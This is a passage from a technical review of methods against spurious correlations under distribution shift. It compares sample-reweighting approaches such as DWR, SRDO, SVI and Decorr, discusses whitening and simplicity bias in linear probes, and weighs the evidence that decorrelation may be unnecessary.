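In the $S_1S_2$ example, each of the eight combinations of $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ has probability 1/8 in the artificial data. In the real data, a combination has probability 0.225 if $V$ agrees with the product and 0.025 if not. The odds of artificial to real are therefore 5/9 and 5, which are exactly the weights that removed the shortcut. SRDO can thus handle a dependence among three features that DWR does not detect, provided the classifier is flexible enough to find it. A logistic regression on the three features would not work here, because no single feature helps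 distinguish real rows from artificial ones.

### What full independence guarantees

Shen and colleagues' bound on the coefficient error does not say which features end up with a coefficient. Xu and colleagues answer that question. They define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set of features $S$ for which

$$E[Y \mid S] = E[Y \mid X],$$

so that the remaining features add nothing to the expected value of $Y$. If $Y$ is a function of the core features plus independent noise, this set consists of the core features. Xu and colleagues prove that if the weights make all the features independent of each other, weighted least squares gives a coefficient of zero to every feature outside the set. The true relation can be as nonlinear as we like.

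The proof is short. Let $X_i$ be a feature outside the set, and $X_{-i}$ all the others.

- The weights depend only on the features, so they leave the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ unchanged. The expected value of $Y$ is still some function $f(X_{-i})$ that does not involve $X_i$.
- In the weighted data $X_i$ is independent of $X_{-i}$, and so of $f(X_{-i})$. Its weighted covariance with $Y$ is therefore zero.
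- The features are uncorrelated in the weighted data, so the coefficient is $\mathrm{Cov}_w(X_i, Y)/\mathrm{Var}_w(X_i) = 0$.

The converse result is weaker. For a feature inside the set, Xu and colleagues show only that some suitable weights give it a nonzero coefficient. They call exceptions very rare, but a U-shaped effect can produce one. If $Y = S^2$ and the weighted distribution of $S$ is symmetric around zero, the coefficient on $S$ is zero, although $S$ determines $Y$. The regression is therefore better at excluding features than at making predictions, and Xu and colleagues use it to select features. They rank the features by coefficient size, keep the top five and train a neural network on those.

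The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The test data differ from the training data by covariate shift only. The version of Colored MNIST described earlier violates this.
- Every combination of feature values has a positive probability. Tables often break this rule, for example when one column marks land backgrounds and another marks water backgrounds.
- The weights achieve exact independence.
- The amount of data is unlimited.

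Xu and colleagues also bound the error when the last two fail. Part of the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Another part is proportional to the mean squared error of the weights, so more data reduces it only if the weights improve. This is a bigger problem for DWR, because its weights may leave the features far from independent however large the sample. StableNet, a later method for deep networks, therefore adds nonlinear functions of the features to DWR's loss.

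In their own simulations, which used 10,000 examples with five core and five spurious features, SRDO ranked every core feature above every spurious one in each of the eight settings whose rankings they list. DWR did well when the nonlinear term was a simple product, but it failed to find the core features when a small neural network generated that term and the spurious correlation was strong.

### How DWR and SRDO did in tests

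The DWR results described earlier came from data with ten features. With more features, most of the improvement in the coefficients disappears. The next table shows the error in the spurious features' coefficients, which should all be zero, for 2,000 training examples and a somewhat weaker selection bias.

| Features | Pairs to decorrelate | Least squares | DWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.243 | 0.052 |
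| 20 | 190 | 0.426 | 0.260 |
| 40 | 780 | 0.661 | 0.606 |

DWR's predictions were more robust than its coefficient estimates. With 40 features, it still reduced the average test error from 0.532 to 0.490 and its standard deviation across test environments from 0.138 to 0.073.

Kuang and colleagues also predicted PM10 air pollution from weather variables such as temperature, humidity and wind. They trained on one US state and tested on ten. DWR did worse than the ordinary methods in states whose weather resembled the training state's, and better in states where the weather was very different. They chose the settings using data from four of the ten states, so the tuning used some information about the shift.

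Shen and colleagues tested SRDO in the simulation described earlier, with ten normally distributed features in correlated pairs. They trained at one correlation and tested over a range of others. These are the results for a training correlation of 0.9:

| Training examples | Test error, least squares | Test error, SRDO | Coefficient error, least squares | Coefficient error, SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
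| 500 | 1.382 | 1.385 | 3.24 | 3.42 |
| 1,000 | 1.476 | 1.225 | 2.96 | 2.54 |
| 2,000 | 1.613 | 1.384 | 3.18 | 2.81 |
| 10,000 | 1.574 | 1.269 | 3.17 | 2.76 |

With 500 examples, SRDO did not improve the predictions, and its coefficients were slightly worse. With 1,000 or more, the predictions were clearly better. SRDO helped less when correlations were weaker, and at a correlation of 0.5 it lowered the test error only from 1.173 to 1.141.

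I would not lean heavily on these numbers.

For the prediction test, Shen and colleagues used the most accurate of their training estimates, which hides some of the variation between runs. The simulation also probably used a different $b(x)$ from the linear one in the paper. When the true function is linear, weights that depend only on the features cannot change the coefficients that least squares approaches as the data grow, so SRDO should have gained nothing at 10,000 examples.

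Their test on real data used house sales in King County, Washington. They trained on houses built between 1900 and 1919, with 16 predictors such as floor area and number of bedrooms, and tested on six building periods up to 2015. SRDO was about as good as the other methods for the two oldest periods and much better for the four later ones. They also trained on WeChat advertising data from users in their twenties and tested on older groups, but the improvement there was moderate. They suggest this is because those features were less collinear to begin with.

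### What the weights cost

A weighted regression is less precise than an unweighted one because it relies heavily on a few examples. Shen and colleagues show that the random error in the coefficients is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{E[w^2]}}{\tilde\gamma\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\tilde\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix. Weighting raises $\tilde\gamma$, which reduces the bias, but it usually raises $E[w^2]$ as well. More data reduces the random error but not the bias, so weighting tends to pay off only in large samples.

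The effective sample size expresses the cost as a number of examples:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{n}{E[w^2]} \quad \text{for weights that average 1.}$$

In the $S_1S_2$ example, $E[w^2] = 0.9 \times (5/9)^2 + 0.1 \times 5^2 \approx 2.8$, so the effective sample size is 36% of the actual sample size. In general, if the shortcut holds in a fraction $q$ of the training data, the effective sample size is $4q(1-q)$ times the actual one. The ratio is 19% for the balanced version of Waterbirds ($q = 0.95$) and 4% for $q = 0.99$.

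These losses multiply across pairs of features. If a data set contains five pairs, each unrelated to the others, and decorrelating each pair alone would leave 36% of the sample, decorrelating all five would leave $0.36^5$, or 0.6%, which is about 60 out of 10,000 examples.

Normally distributed features can be even worse. To make two of them with correlation $\rho$ independent without changing their variances, the weights need

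$$E[w^2] = \frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}}.$$

The average squared weight is only 1.14 at $\rho = 0.3$, but it is infinite at $\rho = 0.5$ and above, because examples in which the two features differ widely are so rare in the real data and have such large weights. Shen and colleagues' simulation had correlations of 0.9. SRDO probably worked there because its classifier underestimated the largest weights, which keeps the variance down but leaves some of the dependence in place.

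Weights chosen to match a known target population also increase variance. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) tests such weights on students' mathematics scores. With the raw weights, only 38% of the model's intervals contained the true value. Estimating the weights from a few summary variables and trimming the extreme ones raised this to 72%. The paper concludes that under a moderate shift the extra variance outweighed the reduction in bias, especially for flexible models.

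### Leaving the core features correlated

Much of this downside comes from breaking up correlations among the core features, which does not help remove the shortcut. A model relies on a spurious feature because of that feature's relation to the core ones, and decorrelating the core features from each other leaves that relation unchanged. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) proposes SVI, a method designed to leave the correlations among core features alone. SVI has to estimate which features are core, and it improves the estimate by alternating between two steps.

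SVI alternates between DWR's search for weights and a regression in which each feature has a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. It treats the gate value $\mu_j$ as the probability that feature $j$ is core. In the next round's search for weights, it multiplies the covariance of features $i$ and $j$ by $1 - \mu_i\mu_j$ before squaring it. This shrinks a pair's term in the loss to about 4% of its original size if both gates are at 0.9, and to 83% if the gates are at 0.9 and 0.1. After the last round, SVI discards the features with low gates and trains a new model on the rest.

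Yu and colleagues tested SVI on data where the core features had correlations of 0.9 with each other, a hard case for methods that decorrelate everything.

| Method | Mean error, $n$ = 1,000 | Largest error, $n$ = 1,000 | Mean error, $n$ = 2,000 | Largest error, $n$ = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.435 | 0.572 | 0.428 | 0.554 |
| DWR | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.421 | 0.475 |
| SRDO | 0.601 | 0.698 | 0.433 | 0.499 |
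| SVI | 0.356 | 0.415 | 0.357 | 0.380 |

With 1,000 examples, DWR and SRDO did worse than least squares even on the largest error, meaning the error in the worst test environment. Protection against the worst case is the main reason to decorrelate. DWR's effective sample size fell as low as a tenth of the actual sample size. SVI did better than least squares at both sample sizes. A single round of SVI without feedback reached a mean error of 0.374 at $n$ = 1,000, so most of the gain came from combining weights with feature selection, and the repeated rounds added a little.

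For nonlinear data, Yu and colleagues combined SRDO's weights with the gates but left out the feedback. With 25,000 examples, the mean error was 0.249 for a plain neural network, 0.176 with gates alone and 0.126 with gates and weights. On the King County house data, SVI beat the other methods in four of five test periods. Yu and colleagues also trained models to predict income using data on white women. The methods differed little on women of other races, but SVI lost less accuracy than the others on men.

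The theory behind SVI is less convincing than these results. Yu and colleagues state that if the correlations between core and spurious features are weak enough, a lasso regression will select exactly the core features with probability approaching 1. They assume that the omitted nonlinear term is uncorrelated with the linear part of the model. The $S_1S_2$ example appears to meet these conditions, since all its features are uncorrelated, but the lasso would still give $V$ a coefficient close to 0.8. The theorem holds only if the omitted term is also uncorrelated with the spurious features, which amounts to assuming that there is no omitted-variable bias. The feedback also carries a risk, because if a strong shortcut opens the gate of a spurious feature in the first round, SVI will treat that feature as core and protect its correlations. In the published runs the spurious coefficients shrank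 from round to round, but Yu and colleagues have no proof that this always happens.

### Cheaper weights

Three other ideas reduce the drawbacks of the weights without requiring us to guess which features are core. The simplest is to apply the weights only partly. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* describes doing this for weights with a known target by raising each weight to a power $\lambda$, where a smaller $\lambda$ brings the weights closer to 1. We can do the same with the independence weights in the $S_1S_2$ example, rescaling them to average 1.

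| Power $\lambda$ | Coefficient on $V$ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 0.8 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 (full weighting) | 0 | 36% |

The last part of the correction has much greater drawbacks than the first. Choosing $\lambda$ is harder here than in the usual setting because there are no target data to check it against.

In *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) run DWR or SRDO several times from random starting points and average the resulting weights. For a version of DWR that also fixes the weighted means at zero, they prove that the average of several solutions is also a solution. Averaging evens out the weights. If two sets each have $E[w^2] = 3$ and are uncorrelated with each other, their average has $E[w^2] = 2$, which raises the effective sample size from 33% to 50%. They report better predictions on synthetic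 and real data. Unlike SVI, the method does not need the target $Y$ to find the weights, and the runs can take place in parallel. But averaging can only remove variation that differs between runs. If full independence requires large weights on a few rare examples, every accurate run will produce those weights, so the average will have them too.

The third idea is to decorrelate one feature at a time. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, do this to measure how important each feature is, which correlation makes difficult. In one of their simulations, $Y$ depended on two features with a correlation of 0.5, and three irrelevant features each had a correlation of 0.8 with both. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, rated the irrelevant features as more important than the relevant ones. For each feature, their method,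 losaw, computes a separate set of sample weights that makes that feature independent of the rest. The user sets a minimum effective sample size, and losaw spreads the largest weights over the other examples until it reaches that minimum. Raising the minimum made predictions more accurate but separated relevant from irrelevant features less well. In simulations with random forests, losaw often improved accuracy on shifted test data while keeping it similar on unshifted data.

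Xu and colleagues state their theorem for weights that make all features independent at once, but their proof that the coefficient on $X_i$ is zero only uses the independence of $X_i$ from the other features. An analyst could therefore test each feature in its own weighted regression. With five unrelated pairs, each regression would keep 36% of the sample instead of 0.6%.

### Decorr: subsets as environments

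Decorr avoids extreme weights by design, and it uses decorrelation for a different purpose, to create environments for invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM looks for one predictor that is optimal in every environment, and it normally needs each example's environment to be labelled. Liao and colleagues use Decorr's subsets as the environments when those labels are missing.

In practice IRM adds a penalty to the training loss. For each environment, it asks how quickly the loss would change if we multiplied all predictions by a number slightly different from 1, and penalises the square of that rate. In the $S_1S_2$ example, consider the predictor $S_1 + S_2 + cV$ in an environment where $V$ agrees with the product in a fraction $q$ of cases. The rate of change is

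$$2c\,\bigl(c - (2q - 1)\bigr).$$

With $q = 0.9$, the rate is zero at $c = 0$ and at $c = 0.8$, so IRM does not rule out the shortcut. If we add an environment with $q = 0.5$, only $c = 0$ makes the rate zero in both environments. IRM therefore needs environments in which the strength of the shortcut differs.

To create them, Decorr gives each example a weight between 0.1 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

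$$\sum_{j,k}\bigl(r^w_{jk} - I_{jk}\bigr)^2 + 100\,\Bigl(\bar w - \frac{1}{k_{\mathrm{env}}}\Bigr)^2.$$

Here $r^w_{jk}$ is the weighted correlation of features $j$ and $k$, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\bar w$ is the average weight and $k_{\mathrm{env}}$ is the number of environments still to form. Each example then enters the new environment with a probability equal to its weight. Decorr repeats this on the remaining examples, and those left at the end form the last environment. It does not use $Y$, because in noisy data a split based on $Y$ would partly sort the examples by their noise.

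Most of the experiments use two environments, one made up of examples chosen for low correlation and the other of the remaining examples. In Liao and colleagues' two-dimensional illustration, the features are nearly uncorrelated in one environment and positively correlated in the other. IRM needs this contrast, but the contrast also makes Decorr a poor test of the claim that uncorrelated training data alone lead to good generalisation.

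The 2024 revision does separate the two effects in simulations, by also training an ordinary model on the low-correlation subset alone.

| Test error | First simulation | Second simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all data | 2.24 | 2.64 |
| Ordinary training on the low-correlation subset | 2.11 | 2.60 |
| Decorr with IRM | 1.85 | 2.12 |

The subset alone accounts for a third of the improvement in the first simulation and for less than a tenth in the second. In the second simulation, IRM did even better (2.00) with environments from k-means, a standard clustering method that is not designed to reduce correlations.

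Liao and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on real data, where they report results only for Decorr combined with IRM. The largest gain was in estimating the number of people in a room from sensor readings, where the mean squared error was 0.773 for ordinary training, 0.352 for k-means with IRM and 0.268 for Decorr with IRM. In predicting whether share prices would rise the next day, Decorr with IRM reduced the error rate from 50.3% to 49.1%, which is still close to chance. On Colored MNIST it reduced the error from 43.3% to 34.9%, compared with 30.2% for IRM with the true environments. On Waterbirds it reduced the average error from 25.8% to 22.7%, but IRM with a random split reached 23.0%, and the 0.3-point difference between the two is smaller than the variation between runs.

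Liao and colleagues also prove that, in a model where the label generates all the features, a single environment with uncorrelated features can be enough to make IRM ignore the spurious ones. However, the theorem applies to an environment whose data arise without correlation, whereas Decorr selects a low-correlation subset of correlated data. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that an invariance method can benefit from environments that differ in how strongly their features are correlated, which is narrower than the claim they start from.

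## The view that feature scale is the problem, and whitening the remedy

The reweighting methods assume that a model picks up a shortcut because of how features occur together in the data. A rival explanation is that the shortcut varies more than the core feature, and ordinary training favours whatever varies most. On this view, the remedy is whitening, which gives all directions in the data the same variance. Holstege and colleagues made a detailed case for this in September 2026.

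### Why whitening leaves least squares unchanged

An invertible linear transformation of the features cannot change the predictions of plain least squares. Suppose whitening replaces $x$ with $z = Mx$. Every linear function of $x$ is also a linear function of $z$, because $x^\top b = z^\top (M^{-1})^\top b$. Both regressions therefore minimise the same squared error over the same set of functions. If the minimiser is unique, their predictions agree on every input, even though their coefficients differ.

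This limits the simple claim that uncorrelated features protect against correlation shift. Whitening cannot remove omitted-variable bias, because the bias is a property of the least-squares solution itself. In the $S_1S_2$ example, $V$ would still have a coefficient of 0.8 after whitening.

Whitening can only matter if something other than the training error influences the choice of model. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty $\tau\lVert b\rVert^2$ on the size of the coefficients. Early stopping ends training before the coefficients minimise the training error. When many models fit the training data perfectly, the training procedure determines which of them we get. All three effects depend on the scale of the features. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) gives an extreme example with the lasso, which also penalises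 large coefficients. On one real data set, the five features with the largest coefficients after standardisation all had coefficients of zero when each feature was instead divided by its largest absolute value.

This can create a shortcut. Suppose a core feature $S$ and a spurious feature $V$ each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and $Y = S$. As in the earlier example, the eigenvalues are 1.8 (the features rise together) and 0.2 (they differ). A model that uses $S$ and ignores $V$ gives both directions equal weight. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient along a direction with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda + \tau)$. With $\tau = 0.2$ the factors are 0.9 and 0.5, so the model learns mostly what the two features have in common. Early stopping has a similar effect. Gradient descent with very small steps reaches a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of the final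 coefficient by time $t$, which at $t = 1$ is 0.83 for the first direction and 0.18 for the second.

| Method | Coefficient on $S$ | Coefficient on $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, with or without whitening | 1 | 0 |
| Ridge, original features | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Ridge, whitened features | 0.83 | 0 |
| Early stopping, original features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Early stopping, whitened features | 0.63 | 0 |

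After whitening, ridge regression and early stopping shrink every direction by the same factor, so $V$ gets no weight. Standardisation would not have helped, because both features already have variance 1. "Scale" here means the variance along each direction, and correlation is one cause of unequal variances. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, found the same effect in photographs, where partly whitening the background reduced the spurious correlation that ridge regression learned.

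### Why classifiers favour directions with large variance

Holstege and colleagues study linear probes, which are linear models that take a trained network's representation $x$ as input and leave the network unchanged. The labels are $y = \pm 1$, and the probe predicts the sign of the score $w^\top x$. The margin of an example is $y\,w^\top x$, which is positive if the prediction is correct.

If one linear classifier gets every training example right, usually many do. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest coefficients among those that give every example a margin of at least 1:

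$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

When a linear classifier can separate the classes, ordinary logistic regression trained by gradient descent also converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier. So does logistic regression with a ridge penalty, as the penalty goes to zero.

A preference for small coefficients favours large features. A feature that equals 1 or −1 needs a coefficient of 1 to produce a margin of 1, which adds 1 to $\lVert w\rVert^2$, while a feature that equals 10 or −10 needs a coefficient of only 0.1, which adds 0.01. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that this advantage can outweigh a perfect core feature. In their simulation, the core feature equals the label, the shortcut is ten times as large and agrees with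 the label in 90% of training examples, and another 298 features are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

The core feature alone would separate the classes with $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 1$. A classifier can instead use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the exceptions through the noise features. The shortcut gives each exception a margin of −1, so the noise features must add 2 to reach a margin of 1. For $k$ exceptions and $d$ noise features with variance 1, this adds roughly $4k/d$ to $\lVert w\rVert^2$. With 10 exceptions and 1,000 noise features, the total $\lVert w\rVert^2$, including the shortcut's weight, is about 0.05, or somewhat more after correcting for the effect of the noise weights on the other examples. Puli and colleagues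 prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut is large enough and the exceptions are few enough relative to the noise features. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than examples.

Holstege and colleagues express the same preference in terms of the covariance matrix. Let $\lambda_k$ be its eigenvalues, and let $v_k$ be the coefficient along direction $k$ after rescaling that direction to variance 1. The scores do not change, and the quantity that the max-margin classifier minimises becomes

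$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

The same amount of influence on the score therefore costs less along a direction with large variance. In the two-feature example above, it costs nine times as much in the direction where the features differ as in the direction where they agree. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty of fixed size has the same bias, since its loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\bigl(1 + e^{-y_i v^\top z_i}\bigr) + \tau\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

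Holstege and colleagues call this a simplicity bias, where a "simple" feature is one with a large eigenvalue. Whitening sets every eigenvalue to 1, so both penalties become plain sums of $v_k^2$ and the bias disappears.

Whitening also changes what the max-margin classifier minimises. In the original coordinates, the sum of $v_k^2$ is $w^\top\Sigma w$, which for centred data is essentially the average squared margin. Every example must still have a margin of at least 1, but larger margins now increase the objective. A classifier whose margins all equal 1 is therefore optimal, if one exists. In the simulation by Puli and colleagues, the core feature alone gives such a classifier. They prove that with fewer features than examples no other classifier has equal margins, so whitening removes the shortcut completely.

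### What the whitened classifier learns

Real core features are noisy, and a representation may have more features than there are training examples. Theorem 1 of Holstege and colleagues covers this case. A spurious attribute $a = \pm 1$ has correlation $\rho$ with the label $y$. The core feature is $y$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the spurious feature is $\gamma$ times the sum of $a$ and noise with the same variance. There are also $q$ irrelevant features. As $n$ and $q$ grow with $q/n$ approaching a constant $\psi > 1$, the coefficients of the whitened max-margin classifier on the core and spurious features approach

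$$w_c = \frac{1 + \sigma^2 - \rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\gamma\,\bigl[(1+\sigma^2)^2 - \rho^2\bigr]}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.8$ (the attribute matches the label 90% of the time) and $\gamma = 5$, the coefficients are 0.97 and 0.004. The spurious feature has a magnitude of about 5, so it moves a typical score by only 0.02. Making the feature larger would not increase this effect, because its coefficient would shrink in proportion.

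With more features than examples, a linear model can match every label exactly, so all the margins can equal 1. The proof shows that the whitened max-margin classifier is then the same as the least-squares fit with the smallest coefficients on the original features. As the sample grows, this fit's coefficients on the core and spurious features approach those from regressing $y$ on these two features alone, which explains the numbers. Replacing the logistic loss with squared error therefore gives the same classifier without whitening. Similarly, Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) report in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* that rescaling the gradient with the sample covariance changes the path of training but, for least squares, leads to the same smallest-coefficient solution.

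The weights may approach their limiting values slowly, because the irrelevant features act like a ridge penalty that fades as $n$ increases. One of the simulations by Holstege and colleagues has 1,000 examples and about 2,000 irrelevant features. For a sample of that size, an intermediate formula in the proof gives a weight of about 0.64 on the core feature and 0.057 on the spurious one. The spurious feature then moves a typical score by 0.28 instead of 0.02. Whitening still did much better than ordinary training in such simulations, and its accuracy was nearly perfect in every group when there were fewer irrelevant features than examples.

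Whitening works worst when $q$ and $n$ are almost equal, because some eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix are then close to zero, and whitening greatly inflates those directions although they contain only noise. In the theorem, the squared size of the noise coefficients is proportional to $\psi/(\psi - 1)$, which is 2 at $\psi = 2$ and 101 at $\psi = 1.01$. Holstege and colleagues therefore usually whiten with a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts each eigenvalue to account for the limited sample.

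### When the core feature is noisier than the shortcut

The theorem assumes that the core and spurious features are equally noisy, and its illustration assumes that neither is very noisy. We can drop both assumptions, because the noise enters the limit only through the regression of $y$ on the two features. If the noise variances are $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$, the coefficients become

$$w_c = \frac{1 + \sigma_s^2 - \rho^2}{D}, \qquad w_s = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_c^2}{\gamma D}, \qquad D = (1+\sigma_c^2)(1+\sigma_s^2) - \rho^2.$$

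The table uses $\rho = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 1$. Its last column is the accuracy on examples where the attribute contradicts the label, leaving out the effect of the irrelevant features.

| Noise variance, core | Noise variance, spurious | Core coefficient | Spurious coefficient | Accuracy on contradicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 64% |
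| 1 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 13% |

In the last row the shortcut gets about twice the weight of the core feature, even though whitening has removed every difference in scale. A classifier that used only the core feature would be right 84% of the time in every group. Whitening fails here because least squares gives more weight to more precise signals, and in the training data the shortcut predicts the label more precisely than the core feature does. The published theorem is correct, but its favourable numbers depend on a core feature that almost determines the label. That assumption may be reasonable for photographs of birds, where a person can nearly always tell the label from the bird, but it is less plausible for a medical prediction based on noisy measurements.

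### Results on real data

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on the final-layer features of networks they had first fine-tuned on each task in the ordinary way. They used ResNet-50, a standard network, for two image tasks, Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT for a text task, MultiNLI. In CelebA, the model has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 24,267 blond people in the training set are men, so gender is a shortcut. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "not", so these words are a shortcut.

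On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation. It also beat both by a statistically significant amount on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. The results were similar with newer networks, except that standardisation did about as well as whitening on CelebA. Whitening needs very little computation and no labels for the spurious attribute. Holstege and colleagues also chose the ridge penalty's strength without such labels.

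To check their explanation, they calculated the average variance of the data along the directions that each probe uses. The original probe relied on directions with large variance, the whitened probe on directions with much smaller variance, and the standardised probe was in between. This fits the success of whitening but not the failure of standardisation, which did about 10 points worse than no preprocessing on Waterbirds. If reliance on large-variance directions were the whole problem, standardisation should have helped a little.

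For MultiNLI, they suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in their sense, and that a model may need them to do the task. Whitening made the probe rely on smaller-variance directions there, but worst-group accuracy stayed about the same.

They also added whitening to three existing methods that fit a new linear probe on validation data. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) uses equal numbers of examples from each group. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) gives more weight to examples that the trained network predicts poorly. NeuronTune first removes features that tend to be large when the network makes mistakes. On Waterbirds, whitening improved DFR and AFR, but with NeuronTune it significantly outperformed only standardisation. On the other two tasks, the only significant change in worst-group accuracy was a loss of 0.8 points for NeuronTune on MultiNLI. This is probably because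 these methods already shift the probe away from large-variance directions, so whitening has less to correct.

### The objection that whitening discards information

Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that a model often cannot generalise at all without the differences in variance that whitening removes. Their theory covers models whose first layer connects every input to every unit and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. Gradient descent changes those weights by adding multiples of the training examples, so the effect on a new example depends only on its inner products with the training examples, which measure how similar they are. The same holds throughout training, so everything the model can learn from the inputs comes from the inner products between examples.

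Whitening removes information about how similar the examples are to one another. If there are at least as many features as examples, it makes all the examples perpendicular to each other and equally long, so no two are more alike than any other two. If the whitening step then includes the test examples, the model can do no better than chance on them. If it uses only the training examples, the model can still interpolate between them, but Wadia and colleagues expect it to do so poorly.

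When there are more examples than features, whitening removes only part of the usable information. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to summarise that information in $n$ examples with $d$ features. The count is about $nd - d^2/2$ before whitening and $nd - d^2$ after it. Whitening removes a third of the numbers when $n = 2d$, but only about 5% when $n = 10d$. They expect the harm to be minimal when $n$ is much larger than $d$.

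Experiments by Wadia and colleagues suggest that whitening can do harm even when examples far outnumber features. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 20% gap remained between simple networks trained on whitened and unwhitened images even with ten times as many examples as features. A convolutional network, which the theory does not cover, also did worse on whitened images. Linear models trained faster on whitened features, but their best test accuracy was always lower. Wadia and colleagues explain this with early stopping. If the directions with large variance contain the signal and the others mostly noise, ordinary training learns the signal first and can stop before it fits the noise. After whitening, it learns both at the same speed.

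Holstege and colleagues accept that whitening discards this information, but they argue that the information steers a model towards simple features, so losing it can help when those features are spurious. The Waterbirds result supports them. The objection is weakest when $n$ is much larger than $d$, but here $n$ is only about $2.3d$, since the training set has 4,795 pictures and ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features.

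But the two papers measure different things. Wadia and colleagues test on data from the same distribution as the training data, while Holstege and colleagues report worst-group accuracy and average accuracy over equally weighted groups. A probe can get worse on typical pictures and better on waterbirds over land. The papers also apply whitening at different stages. The networks in the Waterbirds test had learned from ordinary images, and only the final linear layer used whitened data. Most of the learning was therefore protected from the loss that Wadia and colleagues describe, and the probe results are only weak evidence about whitening the inputs of a whole network.

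Wadia and colleagues also suggest that regularised whitening might avoid most of the harm. They found some support for this in second-order optimisation, a method closely related to whitening that speeds up training. An intermediate version gave a lower test loss than either ordinary gradient descent or the full method. The shrinkage estimator provides some of this regularisation by preventing whitening from inflating directions whose variance is small only by chance. But it is still designed to give all directions equal variance, so it does not preserve any useful tendency for signal to have more variance than noise.

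Whether that ranking is useful depends on where the core feature lies. Amari and colleagues analysed least squares with more parameters than examples, without any distribution shift. Rescaling by the true covariance, which in practice requires extra unlabelled data, helped when labels were noisy, when the model was misspecified or when the signal lay in directions with small variance. Ordinary gradient descent did better when labels were clean or when the signal lay in directions with large variance. Larsson's *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets* (2026) proves a similar result for two independent binary features, one common and one rare. The rare feature has a small variance, so standardisation speeds up learning about it but also amplifies its noise. With a limited number of examples, standardisation improved predictions for cases with the rare feature when that feature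 had the larger effect, and worsened them when the common feature did. The difference remained even when each method used its best learning rate and stopping time.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show the same reversal with a shortcut. Muon is a recent optimiser that equalises the strength of each update across directions, so a network learns strong and weak features at about the same rate. Standard stochastic gradient descent learns the strong ones first. They trained networks on handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position revealed the label, and tested them on digits without it. When the pixel was bright, Muon reached the higher accuracy, as expected from the argument for whitening. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent did better, because the digit was then the stronger feature and the network learned it instead of the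 shortcut.

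## The case that decorrelation is unnecessary or harmful

Reweighting and whitening both assume that correlated features are a problem to fix. Critics can argue that a model may ignore a spurious feature however strongly it correlates with the core one, and that a model that does use the spurious feature predicts better while the correlation lasts. Some decorrelation methods also do more harm than relying on the spurious feature.

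### Correlation alone does not create reliance

To measure how far a model relies on a spurious feature, Bombari and Mondelli swap the core part of each input. Take a picture of a boat on blue water, replace the boat with an object from another picture, and see whether the model's output still tends to match the old label. With $\tilde S$ for the new core features, their measure is

$$C = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f(\tilde S, V),\, Y\bigr).$$

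A model that ignores $V$ has $C = 0$. If $C$ is positive, the output follows the old label because of the background alone.

As noted earlier, least squares with enough data gives $V$ no weight if the target is a linear function of the core features plus noise. They prove that without a penalty this also holds on average in a limited sample, provided that there are at least as many examples as features. If the rows of $Z$ are the examples and $\varepsilon$ is the noise, the fitted coefficients are

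$$\hat\theta = \theta + (Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top\varepsilon.$$

The true coefficients $\theta$ are zero for every spurious feature, and the noise term averages to zero unless the correlation is perfect. The estimated coefficient on $V$ still varies around zero from sample to sample, and correlation makes it vary more. Its standard deviation is about 0.23 with 100 examples, noise of variance 1 and two unit-variance features correlated at 0.9.

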